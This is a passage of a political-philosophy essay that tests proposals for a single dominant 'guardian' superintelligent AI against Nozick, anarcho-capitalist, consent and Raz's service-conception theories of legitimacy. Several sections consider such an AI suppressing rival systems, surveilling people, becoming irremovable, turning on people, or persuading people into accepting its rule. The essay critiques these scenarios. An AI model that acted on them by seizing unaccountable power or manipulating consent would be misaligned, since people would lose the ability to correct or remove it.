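These proposals share one main argument, which is strongest when the danger exists no matter who controls advanced AI. If many people control it, a small group could release an engineered virus. If one country is about to control it, a rival may start a nuclear war to avoid permanent defeat. Either way, there may be nobody left to punish or compensate. Someone therefore has to prevent the harm, and only a protector stronger than every dangerous actor could be relied on to do so.

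Such a protector could also impose its makers' values forever. To avoid this, its proposers would have it prevent only the few harms that nobody can undo and leave other questions, such as whether to form a world government, to people who will be safer and have better advice. The night-watchman post links this to a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would decide carefully what to do with the future. Forethought accepts that installing its guardians would lock something in, but thinks this may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe.

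A reader of the night-watchman post pointed out that any negotiation depends on what each side gets if the talks fail. Today the last resort is war, and a guardian AI would have to replace it with something else. Suppose two island families both want an unclaimed reef, and their protection agency forbids them to fight over it. If they can't agree, the agency might keep everyone off the reef, give it to whoever fished there first, or divide it. The families will bargain differently depending on which rule they expect. On Earth a guardian could rely on existing property rights, but most of space belongs to nobody, so its makers might have to settle some of the questions they hoped to postpone.

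A guardian that only enforces property rights also protects whatever distribution it starts with. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, people may sell their claims to space resources, and *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that those who were rich before advanced AI could buy other people's galaxies. The critic compares this with Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people sold their vouchers in state companies cheaply and a few buyers gained control, and suggests making the shares impossible to sell. The space supplement itself raises the possibility of releasing resources more slowly, with 10 percent distributed now, 10 percent in a century and 10 percent in a millennium.

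*Liberalism Forever* (2026) attacks the long reflection more directly, as a proposal that may "sound liberal in the abstract but risk illiberalism when implemented". It argues that markets and democratic institutions can go on correcting errors and accommodating disagreement in the far future, so people can act on different ideas without waiting for everyone to finish thinking. This is persuasive for mistakes that people can survive, but less so for vacuum decay, because no institution would be left to learn from it.

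Nozick left open whether rights may be overridden to avert a catastrophe. A guardian AI would not always need such an exception, because anyone in the state of nature may stop an attacker, including someone about to release a lethal virus. The exception becomes important when the guardian restrains people who have attacked nobody, such as a laboratory training an ASI for medical research or colonists who want to leave without a guardian aboard. Nozick's principle of compensation might allow the guardian to forbid these activities as too risky, but it would then have to compensate the people it stopped. If its makers rely on the exception instead, they need to show that the catastrophe is likely enough and that milder measures would not prevent it.

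Forethought's colonists are the harder case, because most colonies would never do anything terrible. Forethought argues that a small risk repeated across enough star systems becomes a near certainty, though it notes that vacuum decay is different because it may be physically impossible everywhere. But railway accidents are nearly certain too, and Nozick would not ban railways for that reason. The reply has to be that the destruction of the universe, unlike a railway accident, would leave no survivors to compensate.

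An emergency also permits only what is needed to deal with it. Someone who crosses a stranger's land to escape an axe murderer doesn't acquire a right to patrol it afterwards. This gives the proposers a moral reason, besides prudence, to make a guardian temporary. Goertzel sets a term of 200 years. The night-watchman post allows for retirement. Forethought suggests that its guardians could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, although the risk of great suffering would then remain.

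### Which of Nozick's steps the proposals contain

The three proposals give a guardian AI some of the minimal state's functions, but the AI would not acquire them the way Nozick's agency does.

| Nozick's account | *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* | Forethought | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals hire protectors one by one | No. Major powers agree on a specification | No. Every fast probe must carry a guardian | No. Governments cooperate, or one party acts alone |
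| One agency becomes dominant without anyone planning it | No. Its builders intend it to be dominant | No. It arrives with the colonists and stays stronger than them | No. Its makers give it surveillance and robots |
| The agency forbids risky enforcement by others | In part. It stops invasions and rival ASIs | In part. It stops dangerous technology and unguarded probes | In part. It stops technology that threatens its work |
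| It protects the people it has disarmed, as compensation | It protects them, but as a public good | It protects them, but as a public good | It protects them, but as a public good |
| It acts mainly on individuals | No. It acts mainly on states | It watches colonies and the people in them | Yes. It oversees everyone |
| It only protects people and enforces contracts | Narrower on crime, wider on space and negotiation | Nearly, apart from possible taxes for public goods | No. It also works to end disease and scarcity |

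The proposals depart most from Nozick in the first, second and fourth rows, which contain his argument for legitimacy. They rest instead on necessity and, for the night-watchman post, on agreement among great powers, which is not the same as agreement among the people those powers govern.

One could try to repair this by replacing Nozick's individuals with states, since Locke's independent rulers have no common judge and could perhaps hire a common protector. But Nozick's side constraints protect separate persons, and a state has no life apart from those of its members. A guardian that protected states from one another could leave people at the mercy of their own governments. The night-watchman post lessens this problem by having the guardian also prevent genocide and AI-enforced dictatorship, but the guardian would then have to interfere inside states whose borders it also defends.

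### Who started the violence

Another reader of the night-watchman post objected that nobody can rigorously define the initiation of violence. It is unclear, for example, whether squatting or trespassing counts. The same difficulty arises if China sends police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a government begins to massacre an ethnic group and the group tries to secede. The guardian would have to decide whether to step in, and whether to let another country do so.

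Whether someone started the violence depends on who had which rights beforehand, so more precise wording would not be enough to resolve the difficulty. On the island, the woman who takes the boat from a client's mooring is recovering her property if the boat is hers and stealing if it isn't. Likewise, Chinese police in Taipei would be enforcing the law or invading, depending on who is sovereign there. A guardian therefore can't stop aggression while remaining neutral about who has which rights.

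The researcher proposes settling the foreseeable cases by negotiation. An ideal specification might forbid an invasion of Taiwan, but the researcher accepts, regretfully, that it may need an exception to get China to sign. The framers of the US Constitution likewise compromised over the slave trade because every state wanted a union. The night watchman could refer later ambiguities to a court-like panel of humans, AIs or both. It could also simulate what a named panel would agree on, or follow the terms the world powers would reach in a fair bargain weighted by their power.

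This probably answers the worry that no list of rules can be complete, since courts routinely apply incomplete laws. It does much less for people outside the bargain. The enslaved had no seat at the Constitutional Convention, and the people of Taiwan might have none when the powers wrote the exception. If the guardian also stopped Taiwan from building an AI that could defend the island, it would have disarmed Taiwan and then withheld protection, which Nozick says an ultraminimal state may not do.

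Weighting the bargain by power makes this worse. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a similar complaint about the slowdown in *AI 2040*, under which a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", would decide which training practices are unsafe. It objects that agreements are normally meant to limit the use of brute force, and that nations would be reluctant to sign one that merely channeled it. Nozick's agency also prevails by strength, but it has to apply a principle open to everyone, and no such principle would support a Taiwan exception.

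A guardian with a smaller task would avoid some of these disputes, such as who owns Taiwan. A reader who had independently proposed a "Guardian AI" argued that it should stop rival self-improving AIs and self-replicating weapons, such as engineered viruses, and warned that general peacekeeping would be much harder. But this guardian would leave countries free to invade one another with conventional weapons, and a government losing such a war might still use nuclear weapons.

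## The anarcho-capitalist view: no agency may shut out honest competitors

Anarcho-capitalists think that competing private firms should supply all protection and justice, with no state. They don't mind if one agency on the island grows large because people like its service, but they object if it uses force to keep out a competitor that respects everyone's rights.

Roy Childs put this objection to the novelist Ayn Rand in a 1969 open letter, *Objectivism and the State*. Rand favoured a government that alone enforces the rules in its territory and uses force only against people who used it first. Childs argued that no government can do both.

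Suppose an islander decides that a friend's new agency would protect her better than the old one, and for less money. Like the old agency, the new one uses force only against aggressors. If the old agency shuts down the new one, it initiates force against people who have attacked nobody. If it allows the competition, it becomes one firm among several, and the island has no state. Childs added that the new agency needn't be better, because its customers are entitled to judge that for themselves.

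According to Warren, Rand responded by cancelling Childs's subscription to her newsletter. The letter still persuaded several people who later became influential free-market anarchists. Childs eventually returned to supporting a minimal state, but he never published his reasons.

Rand argued that retaliation requires objective rules of evidence and punishment. Childs replied that steelmaking also requires objective rules, but that this doesn't justify a coercive monopoly on steel. The comparison is imperfect because a buyer who distrusts one mill's standards can go to another, while a man accused of theft can't choose his accuser's court. Even an honest agency can convict the wrong man, and its guards then use force on someone who attacked nobody.

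This gives Nozick a reply to the dilemma. In a 2024 essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Nozick's book, the philosopher Eric Mack explains the reply by sorting honest agencies according to how likely they are to violate the rights of the dominant agency's clients. The dominant agency must leave low-risk agencies alone. It may stop agencies that pose a moderate risk but must compensate them, and it may stop very high-risk agencies without compensation.

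Mack compares the middle case to a huge dead tree on your neighbour's land that has a 10 percent chance of falling on your house in a storm. That risk may be too small to make him pay for removing the tree but too large for you to put up with. So you may require him to have it taken down if you pay some or all of the bill. In Childs's terms, the dominant agency would still be using force against people who have attacked nobody, but Nozick thinks it may do so if it compensates them.

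### Whether one agency would come to dominate

In 1977 the first issue of the *Journal of Libertarian Studies* carried replies to Nozick from several anarchists. Rothbard's reply, as reprinted by Mises Daily, opens with the historical claim that every state with a documented origin began in violence, conquest and exploitation. This objection does not affect the weak reading of Nozick's argument, on which he only describes a possible state. It is also weaker against a guardian AI than against existing states, because nobody has built one yet and its makers could still try to do better than the founders of states did.

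Rothbard then disputes Nozick's argument that many agencies would become one. He thinks it absurd to expect agencies to fight, since fighting is expensive and drives clients away. They would agree on judges in advance, as part of the service they sell. Nozick expects such agreements too, but concludes that they would produce a single federal judicial system. Rothbard replies that every dispute has two sides and needs only one judge whom both accept, so different pairs of agencies could use different judges. He says the United States had more than 23,000 professional arbitrators, with no sign of a local monopoly among them. However, those arbitrators worked in a country whose courts would enforce their decisions, so their number is little evidence of what would happen on an island with no courts.

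Rothbard also asks why protection should favour large firms. He says there is a stronger case for calling insurance a natural monopoly, because a larger pool of customers tends to lower premiums, yet insurers compete. He doesn't examine his historical examples, such as the courts at the medieval fairs of Champagne, closely enough.

John Sanders, in *The Free Market Model Versus Government*, describes a possibility that Nozick overlooks. Suppose there are three agencies. The harbour agency always beats the hill agency, the hill agency always beats the forest agency, and the forest agency always beats the harbour agency. No agency would dominate, and each pair might strike its own bargain. Sanders concludes that a state could arise from anarchy but needn't. He admits that this isn't very damaging to Nozick's argument, which needs only a possible route to a state that violates no rights.

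Mack gives Nozick's best answer, which doesn't depend on agencies fighting each other. People want a protector whose disputes with other protectors end peacefully, so they prefer agencies that belong to a network with agreed judges. A larger network includes more of a client's possible opponents, which makes it more attractive to new clients. Essential Scholars (2023), in a chapter on Nozick's argument, adds that firms that always agreed would probably merge for efficiency.

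Childs denied that such a network is a monopoly, and compared it with the world's farmers. The writer Julian Sanchez sides with Nozick because he thinks the resulting balance of power matters more than how the agencies arrived at it. Rothbard's own account makes Sanchez's view hard to dismiss, because it requires all the agencies to agree on a basic law code that forbids anyone to invade another's person or property, and treats any agency that breaks the code as an outlaw. If the agencies in the network jointly decide who is an outlaw, and nobody can resist them, they jointly decide who gets to use force.

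Rothbard's network would still differ from Nozick's state because anyone who followed the code could open an agency without the network's permission. So the number of firms matters less than whether the existing ones are allowed to keep newcomers out.

Mises Wire finds another gap in Nozick's argument for the minimal state. If the larger agency keeps attracting clients, there seems to be no reason for it to stop growing while a substantial number of people remain outside. But if everyone joins, there are no independents to prohibit or compensate, so the argument has no one to apply to. The likely answer is that people don't choose their protectors on price and convenience alone. A few islanders might stay out because they dislike the agency or are anarchists. Nozick doesn't need many of them, since even one unwilling person raises the question of whether the agency may stop her from enforcing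 her own rights.

### Whether it may forbid the others

Sanders grants most of this for the sake of argument and raises a version of Childs's dilemma against Nozick. Nozick said at first that a state must announce that it will punish everyone it finds to have used force without its permission. If the dominant agency announces this, Sanders argues, it threatens people who have a right to enforce their own rights. If it stays within its own rights, it must let independents settle quarrels among themselves and let them punish even its clients by a procedure that it knows to be the same as its own. It then doesn't meet Nozick's condition and isn't a state. Nozick avoids the dilemma only by loosening his definition of a state, which Sanders takes as a tacit admission of failure.

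Sanders is right that the definition changed. But whether the guards on the island may stop the woman with the missing boat doesn't depend on whether we call their employer a state. His argument works better as an objection that Nozick justified less than he set out to, since the agency rules only on conflicts that involve its clients.

The agency also protects fewer people than a state does. Nozick's principle requires it to protect only the independents it has prohibited from using their own methods, and only against its clients. Sanders points out that the agency owes nothing to an independent whose method is reliable. If the boat's owner were a careful investigator, the agency would have to let her punish the thief but would not have to protect her.

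Rothbard's more fundamental objection is to the ban itself. He would let people use force only against someone engaged in an overt act of aggression. Once people may use it against activities that merely frighten them, he says, "the sky is then the limit". By that reasoning, a government could prohibit alcohol because drinkers commit more crimes and cause more accidents, and compensate them with free grape juice. It could also pick out supposed future criminals in primary school and lock them up. He adds that the independents could equally ban the dominant agency as too risky, and then everyone would be at war again.

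Nozick has a partial answer. Mack's middle category includes only activities that impose more risk than a person should have to tolerate, and having a beer at home doesn't impose that much. The duty to compensate would also make sweeping bans expensive, though Barnett and Robert Paul Wolff attack the idea of compensation. But on the island, the agency decides how much risk is too much. Rothbard also claims, following Childs, that one can measure risk only where the same event recurs many times, as in a lottery. This seems too strong for careless driving, since insurers price that risk. It is more plausible for an event that has never happened.

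The hardest case for Nozick is an honest rival that is just as careful as the dominant agency. Mack notes that Nozick requires people to tolerate procedures about as reliable as their own, so it is unclear what would entitle the agency to interfere with a rival that copied its procedures exactly. Nozick answers that the agency may demand evidence by regularly inspecting the rival's methods, and may make the rival give up those it judges too risky. If the rival refuses inspection, the agency may treat it as unreliable, even if it is perfectly reliable. Mack takes this to mean that the rival becomes a dependent affiliate of the agency.

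The rival has the same right to inspect the agency. Nozick grants this and says the agency is merely the only one strong enough to enforce its judgments. Mack compares the two firms to two people who see a $20 bill on the pavement. Each is free to take it, and the quicker one does the other no wrong. In a footnote, however, he wonders whether the stronger agency is more like someone who shoves the other person aside to get there first. The shove seems the better comparison, because the agency also stops its rival from inspecting it.

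### Running the process backwards

Mack thinks Childs answered Nozick better than Rothbard did. *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back* (Childs, 1977) starts with a minimal state and tries to show that permissible steps would lead from it back to anarchy. Rothbard quotes this argument at length.

A new agency copies the minimal state's procedures and lets the state sit in on its trials. The state can't call this agency too risky without implying the same about itself. But the state has extra costs, because it compensates the independents and pays for the inspections, so the new agency can charge less and clients leave the state for it. To compete, the state stops compensating the independents and becomes an ultraminimal state again. Other agencies open and build up good records, and eventually the state gives up inspecting them because agreements are cheaper, which leaves it as one firm among many.

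The price difference might be small at first. Suppose the island's agency spends $100 a year protecting each person and charges the 50 independents half of that. The missing $2,500 adds about $2.60 a year to each of its 950 clients' bills. If half of those clients left, the surcharge would double.

In one step of Childs's argument, the state stops compensating people while it still restrains them, which violates their rights on Nozick's terms. Childs could drop that step and rely on the higher price alone. Nozick could reply that the state still inspects the new agency, so the monopoly survives even if most clients move. Childs's argument requires the state to give up inspecting, which it might never do. Still, he shows that an honest minimal state has to tolerate the rivals most likely to take its customers.

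A guardian AI that needed no paying clients would escape this pressure. It could less easily escape Childs's other question, which Rothbard also quotes: what would check the power of an agency that alone judges disputes about its own functions?

### Outlaws and honest rivals among AI systems

According to Mack, Rothbard and Nozick agree that honest agencies may forcibly suppress an agency that sells protection to criminals. Similarly, Childs said in the open letter that if either the new agency or the old government initiated force, the other could retaliate.

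So a guardian AI may stop a rival system that is releasing a virus or seizing other people's weapons, and anarcho-capitalists needn't object, however strong the guardian is. But it would be using a right that everyone has, so if it attacked people itself, anyone could rightly resist it, though they would probably fail.

The night-watchman post goes further, proposing an AI that would prevent anyone from building an ASI of comparable power that was not aligned to it. Suppose Brazil, which has attacked nobody, starts training such a system to run its hospitals and defend its borders. If the guardian AI blocks the training, it initiates force. If it allows the training, it will lose its overwhelming power and so will no longer be a guardian. Childs's dilemma applies to this case at least as well as it did to Rand's government.

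Nozick's view leaves the guardian more room, because the guardian could audit Brazil's system. How much room depends on what "aligned to it" means. If the new system only has to keep the same rules, the requirement is close to the inspection Nozick allows, and Brazil could meet it by opening its training to auditors. If the new system has to obey the guardian whatever the guardian does, the requirement goes beyond Nozick's principle, under which the strong must tolerate rivals about as reliable as themselves.

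Childs argued against Rand by pointing to relations between countries. An American and a Canadian who quarrel across the border have no common government. If people need a common judge, he said, then governments need one too, which leads to a government for the entire universe. He expected Rand to find this conclusion unacceptable. People who propose a guardian AI accept a limited version of it, and Forethought would put a guardian in every star system that people settle. These proponents could also use Childs's remark that war between governments is "a thousand times more terrible" than a conflict between agencies.

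### Whether danger makes a rival an outlaw in advance

Under Rothbard's test, training an ASI is not an overt act of aggression, so nobody may forcibly prevent it. Warren's test is a little broader. He would let people defend themselves against an act they can reasonably judge to be the start of an attack, such as a robbery with a gun that turns out to be unloaded. A government that announced a plan to conquer its neighbours with an ASI would probably meet Warren's test while still training the system.

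Most cases would be less clear. Brazil's engineers may mean well and still not know what their system will do. Warren admits in a footnote that his test would not obviously support bans on drunk driving or dangerous science experiments, and training an ASI whose goals nobody can verify looks like a dangerous experiment. An anarcho-capitalist can consistently hold that a neighbour may make a lethal virus in his kitchen, but few people will agree.

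Warren also imagines Professor Evil, whose machine will destroy reality at the press of a button. Natural-rights theorists disagree about whether anyone may violate the professor's rights to stop him, but Warren thinks it is permissible to kill a mad scientist to save the world. The case differs from Brazil's because the machine is finished and has no other use. Warren's exception also applies only when the catastrophe is imminent, so a training run with a year to go might not qualify. Supporters of a guardian AI will say that it may be too late to stop an attack once it is imminent.

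This reply weakens as the guardian gets stronger. A system that could shut down a hostile ASI within minutes can wait for an overt act. Sanders makes a similar point about the island, where guards and strong locks might lower the risk to clients enough that the agency wouldn't have to forbid anything. The case for banning a rival in advance is strongest when the guardian couldn't protect people in any other way, for instance because the rival was close to matching it or could release something that nobody could contain.

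In Rothbard's alternative to a monopoly, honest agencies keep one another in check. If one turns outlaw, the others can fight it, whereas nobody can protect people from the state. If each ASI independently had a 1 percent chance of ever turning on people, a single guardian that nobody could stop would bring a 1 percent chance of disaster. With twenty comparable systems, the chance that at least one turns is about 18 percent, but the rest may stop it. Twenty are safer than one only if they would stop an outlaw more than about 95 percent of the time. That may be realistic for an attempt to seize territory, but it looks optimistic for an engineered virus. Systems that shared a design might also turn together.

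If danger does justify a ban, the ban must also cover the guardian's own systems. The night-watchman post expects its AI to keep improving itself, and every improvement produces a more powerful, untested system. Nozick's agency may enforce only principles that everyone has a right to apply. So a guardian that forbade Brazil to train an ASI that Brazil could not prove safe would have to prove its own upgrades safe and let someone else check the proof.

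## The consent view: no authority over those who have not agreed

Even if a guardian AI submits every upgrade to outside inspectors and never attacks anyone, the woman with the missing boat can still say that she never agreed to be guarded. Consent theorists think the guardian has no authority over her until she agrees, however well it protects her.

### Locke's rule and Hume's ship

Locke argues in the *Second Treatise of Government* that because people are by nature free, equal and independent, nobody can come under another person's political power "without his own consent". Any number of people may form a community, since this leaves everyone else as free as before. Once they have joined, the majority decides. He thought a community that needed everyone's agreement for each decision would break up almost at once, because illness and business keep people away from meetings and those who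 attend disagree.

Locke requires each member's consent to form a community, but only a majority's consent to govern it afterwards. If 950 of 1,000 islanders founded a community, 476 of them could tax the other 474, but even all 950 together could not tax the 50 who stayed out.

Hardly anyone formally joins a country, so Locke also allowed for tacit consent. He thought that people who own land in a country, lodge there for a week or merely travel on its roads agree to obey its laws while they are there. *Consenting Adults*, Justice Harvard's notes to a lecture on Locke, presents this as his answer to people who complain that a majority takes their property when it taxes them. They agreed to the taxes by choosing to live in the society. Locke says that someone who has consented only tacitly may leave and join another country, or help to found a new one in an unoccupied part of the world.

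The Scottish philosopher David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying in a country counts as consent only if a person thinks he has a choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on small daily wages can't really leave. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off. Staying aboard doesn't mean the man freely accepts the captain's rule. Hume thought the clearest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws.

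Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation a government can have, but he thought that almost no government had ever had it. He still held that governments have authority, because society could not survive unless people obeyed. He thought that basing the duty to obey on a promise adds nothing, because we must keep promises for the same reason.

This explains why people should obey some government, but not why they should obey the one they have. Hume admits that the second question is often hard, and he gives great weight to how long a ruler has held power. He says that a nation that first sees a family as usurpers comes in time to regard them as its lawful rulers. That may be tolerable for royal families, which can die out or lose a war. But a guardian AI that nobody could remove would gain a right to rule in the same way, no matter who had built it or why.

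### A useful state with no right to rule you

Simmons shares Hume's doubts about tacit consent but draws the opposite conclusion. If almost nobody has consented, then governments have authority over almost nobody. He compares the state to an insurance company, which may be efficient, charitable and exemplary in its dealings with willing customers, but has no right to make you a customer and bill you, even if it would fail without you. Simmons thinks a state may defend its willing members against attack, but he doesn't count refusing to take part as an attack.

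One might reply that everyone has a duty to support just institutions. Simmons answers that such a duty would apply equally to all just states. The duty can't explain why an islander should pay taxes to her own state when an equally just but poorer state needs the money more.

Simmons sets a demanding standard for consent. According to Morris (1995), in *Review of A. John Simmons, On the Edge of Anarchy*, consent must be voluntary, intentional and informed, and nobody can inherit an obligation from someone else's consent. Simmons concludes that no existing state is legitimate with respect to even a majority of its subjects, though he still thinks that some of them do enough good to deserve support.

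He also thinks that anyone may stop certain grave wrongs, even without authority. He says that even the government of Nazi Germany was justified in punishing rapists. A guardian AI could therefore stop a massacre or the release of a lethal virus without anyone's consent, but it would need consent to tax people, demand their obedience, or restrict those who threaten nobody.

Followers of Kant object that each person has a duty to live under common laws, because nobody's rights are secure without them. Simmons replies that a state can secure rights without everyone's participation, so a few people who opt out and harm nobody do no wrong. This seems right about ordinary policing but less convincing about engineered viruses, because a single unsupervised person might cause a disaster.

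Simmons's theory can partly accommodate such cases. He says that a person must accept membership in a state if this is the only way to fulfil another moral duty. If submitting to inspection were the only way a laboratory could avoid endangering its neighbours, its duty not to endanger them might require it to submit. This argument doesn't apply to the woman with the boat, because she has no laboratory.

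### What compensation leaves out

Nozick's agency stops the woman from punishing a client by her own methods and protects her in return. A consent theorist would say that she never agreed to this exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a boxing match to illustrate how consent changes people's rights. A boxer who agrees to fight gives his opponent permission to hit his nose. Someone who punches a stranger and then pays him may have settled what he owes, but the stranger still hasn't consented to the punch.

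Nozick could reply that the agency claims no authority over the woman and only defends its clients' procedural rights. A consent theorist might accept this when her methods are plainly bad. But if a client may resist any method his agency hasn't approved, the right to enforce is of little use to anyone outside the agency.

Simmons points out that consent still has a role in Nozick's theory. Nozick suggests that the right to punish may belong to everyone jointly. If so, the agency has a better claim to exercise it than anyone else on the island, because 950 people have given it their shares. Simmons infers that a minimal state imposed by force, without many willing clients, would have no greater right to enforce justice than some group of its subjects. This is a problem for the night-watchman proposal, because governments would install the guardian and no individual would hire it, so its monopoly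 would rest on strength alone.

### Wolff on obedience and Huemer on the vigilante

Wolff, in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), asks whether anyone could ever have the authority that states claim, which he defines as the right to command and to be obeyed. To obey, in his sense, is to do what someone says because he says it. Wolff argues that a responsible adult has to work out for himself what he ought to do. He may learn from others by following their reasoning and seeing that it is valid, as a mathematician learns from a colleague's proof, but he may not simply take their word, as people accept an explorer's account of a place they can't see. A person who obeys because of a command gives up his autonomy, though he remains responsible for what he does. Wolff looked for a way to reconcile authority with autonomy, failed to find one, and became a philosophical anarchist, someone who thinks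 that existing states lack legitimate authority.

He concedes that giving up some autonomy can be reasonable, as when a patient follows a doctor's orders. Deferring to a superintelligent system would take this concession much further, because people probably could not follow much of its reasoning and would have to treat it as an explorer.

A guardian AI might avoid Wolff's objection by not requiring obedience. It can destroy an invader's missiles whether or not the invader thinks he ought to obey. It would then have power over the invader without having authority, as Wolff says of a gunman who takes his wallet. Its use of force would still need a justification.

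In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), the philosopher Michael Huemer tests whether states can justify their authority. He imagines a village plagued by vandals whom nobody is trying to stop. You take a gun, catch some of them and lock them in your basement. After a few weeks, you tell your neighbours that crime has fallen and bill each of them $100. You will lock up anyone who refuses to pay. Almost everyone would call this kidnapping and extortion, even if the village was safer. Huemer argues that governments do the same things, and that none of the usual explanations, including the social contract, shows why governments may do them if you may not.

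The comparison with the vigilante is strongest where he bills the villagers, but a guardian AI might never charge anyone, since the night-watchman post suggests that it could earn its own money. Locking up the vandals is easier to defend, because in Locke's state of nature anyone may punish a wrongdoer in proportion to the offence. Suppose, though, that the vigilante also forbade the villagers to hire another watchman or to build anything that might one day be stronger than he is. The night-watchman AI would impose this kind of ban on rival ASIs, so Huemer's question applies to it even if its protection is free.

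### Raz's reply: authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the main reply to the consent view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called his account the service conception because it treats authorities as existing to serve the people they direct. Himma sets out its two main parts in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*. The dependence thesis requires authorities to base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people they direct. Under the normal justification thesis, an authority is justified to the extent that those people are more likely to do what they have reason to do by following its directives than by following their own judgment.

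Suppose the island's harbour has a dangerous reef and a harbourmaster who knows the tides. Sailors run aground on one trip in 20 when they trust their own judgment, and on one in 100 when they follow her orders. A sailor already has reason to avoid the reef, and following her orders makes him more likely to avoid it, so on Raz's account she has authority over him in the channel whether or not he agreed to it. Raz adds that her order should replace the sailor's own calculation. If he followed her only when he agreed, he would go back to making his own mistakes.

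This is a good answer to Wolff, since a person can work out for himself that he should defer, but it is less clearly an answer to Simmons. Himma considers the normal justification thesis both as a reason for an individual to accept someone as an authority and as a condition for a state's moral legitimacy. The thesis is much more plausible as the first. The sailor would be foolish to ignore the harbourmaster, but it doesn't follow that she may board his boat and take the tiller, especially if he is the only person at risk.

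A superintelligent AI would seem to pass Raz's test far too easily. If it judged better than humans in nearly every field, then nearly everyone would do better by following its directives on diet, money and marriage. Raz's theory contains several limits that prevent this:

- Authority varies from person to person and from subject to subject. An expert pharmacologist may not be bound by the government's judgment about which drugs are safe.
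- In some matters it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. Raz calls this the independence condition, and choosing a friend or a spouse is a natural example.
- People must be able to tell that the authority meets the test. Raz stressed this in a later paper, published in 2006.

Preventing war and engineered plagues fits within these limits better than most things governments do. Nobody's autonomy requires the freedom to start an epidemic, and a government that fears a surprise attack may have reason to disarm only if something reliable restrains its rivals. So Raz's theory could support a guardian AI with a narrow task, if people could check its reliability. It gives much less support to a guardian whose specification was negotiated between great powers. For example, the people of Taiwan have no reason of their own to accept an exception that lets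 China invade them, so a guardian that followed the exception would have no authority over them on that point.

The independence condition is the main limit on a wiser AI's interference in people's lives, and somebody has to decide which matters it covers. If the AI decides, people have to rely on its judgment about which matters they can decide for themselves. A guardian's makers would do better to write the boundary into its task, even though a more intelligent system might draw it more accurately.

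### Whether a treaty can bind people who did not sign it

The night-watchman proposal relies on an agreement among the major powers, and an example in the post itself counts against this. In the example, England gives the other major powers all of Canada in 1700 in exchange for the entire Milky Way outside the Earth. The post argues that we should regard such a treaty as illegitimate, because those powers did not speak for people alive now or in the future and had no idea how much they were giving up.

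The example is about claims to space, but both reasons also apply to a treaty that sets up a guardian AI. The United States and China together have a little over a fifth of the world's people, so even if all their citizens agreed, almost four in five people would not have agreed. Also, no one today knows what people might lose by accepting a protector they can't remove.

A defender could appeal to Locke, who thought that people who join a community accept what its majority decides. If citizens have authorized their government, it can perhaps agree to a treaty for them, but Simmons thinks most never authorized it. Hume makes a similar point about England's Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced the king. He says a majority of seven hundred men decided this for nearly ten million people, and the new government punished anyone who refused to submit.

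Later generations are harder to include. Locke held that a father can't bind his children by any agreement. Hume wrote that if one human generation disappeared before the next arrived, as with silkworms and butterflies, each could choose its own government. Because human generations overlap, he thought the young must mostly follow the constitution they find. About 130 million people are born each year, so even if every living person accepted a guardian, it would soon be guarding hundreds of millions of people who had never agreed to it.

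Much of a guardian's work doesn't depend on consent. People who never signed a treaty against genocide have no valid complaint when it stops them from committing one. The treaty does need their consent where it forbids things they would otherwise be free to do, such as building an ASI or settling another star system. It also needs their consent to the rules for amending it. If the major powers could amend the guardian's duties only by consensus, one power could hold everyone to a clause that the rest of humanity had come to regret. A treaty that lapsed every 30 years unless people renewed it would answer the objection better, though each renewal would give rivals a date to prepare for.

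### Consent with nowhere else to go

Locke's account of tacit consent assumes that people can leave, even if only for unoccupied land. Hume objected that a man carried onto a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. If a guardian AI covered the whole Earth, people would have even less chance to leave, because they would be under the same guardian wherever they moved. Staying on Earth would therefore be no evidence that a person accepted it.

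One could object that people are already in this position, because states claim almost all habitable land, as Simmons notes, and back their claims with irresistible force. But there are about 200 states, and a person who moves from one to another at least changes who rules her. Millions of refugees have risked great danger to do so. A guardian that left existing states in place would preserve this choice but add a ruler that nobody could leave.

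Forethought's guardians, which would travel with colonists to other stars, do better by this standard, at least at first. If Earth had no guardian, the colonists could know the terms and be free to stay at home, so those who left would be much like Hume's foreigner, who settles in a country whose laws he knows. Their children would be more like the sleeping man, because they would be born in the colony and any fast probe that could take them away would have to carry another guardian.

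### Asking everyone

Locke thought unanimous consent "next to impossible" partly because people could not all attend a meeting. Wolff proposed in 1970 that voting machines attached to television sets could let a whole nation vote directly on its laws. The obstacle Locke described has now nearly gone, since a campaign could reach most adults by phone, and an AI could explain the terms to each of them in their own language and answer their questions.

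The harder condition is that refusing must make a difference. If the guardian is already running and will treat everyone the same whatever they answer, signing is an empty gesture. The makers would have to ask people before switching it on, and say what would happen to those who refused. They should also not let the guardian persuade people to accept. Many social scientists since Weber have held that a regime is legitimate if its subjects believe it is. Simmons objects that a state could then make itself legitimate by mind control. A guardian that can explain its terms to billions of people may also be able to talk them into accepting.

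If 99.9 percent of the world's nearly 6 billion adults agreed, almost 6 million would still refuse, and children could not consent until they grew up. On Simmons's view, refusers can prevent the guardian from having authority over them, but they cannot veto its existence. He suggests that states could offer several classes of citizenship, including a status for residents who are not citizens, and a guardian could do something similar. Refusers would pay nothing and would have no right to use the guardian to enforce their contracts. It would still stop them from killing people, since anyone may stop a killing.

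Surveillance would be a harder problem, because the guardian could not know that a refuser was making a virus without watching him, and the consent view would let it search his house only if it had evidence against him. But it could rely on the people who had agreed. Laboratory suppliers could promise not to sell dangerous materials to anyone who refused inspection, and chip makers could promise the same about the hardware needed to train an ASI. This would violate no one's rights, because nobody has a right to make others trade with him.

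This would work well against scattered individuals but badly against a country that had its own chip factories and whose people had mostly refused to consent. The guardian would then have to leave the country alone or use force. Simmons says anyone may push a drowning swimmer away from an overloaded lifeboat if the swimmer would otherwise sink it, so Simmons could allow force if the country's ASI threatened everyone to a similar degree. Nozick would allow force at a lower level of danger, but would require the guardian to compensate the people it stopped.

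## The public-authority view: private power does not become public by growing

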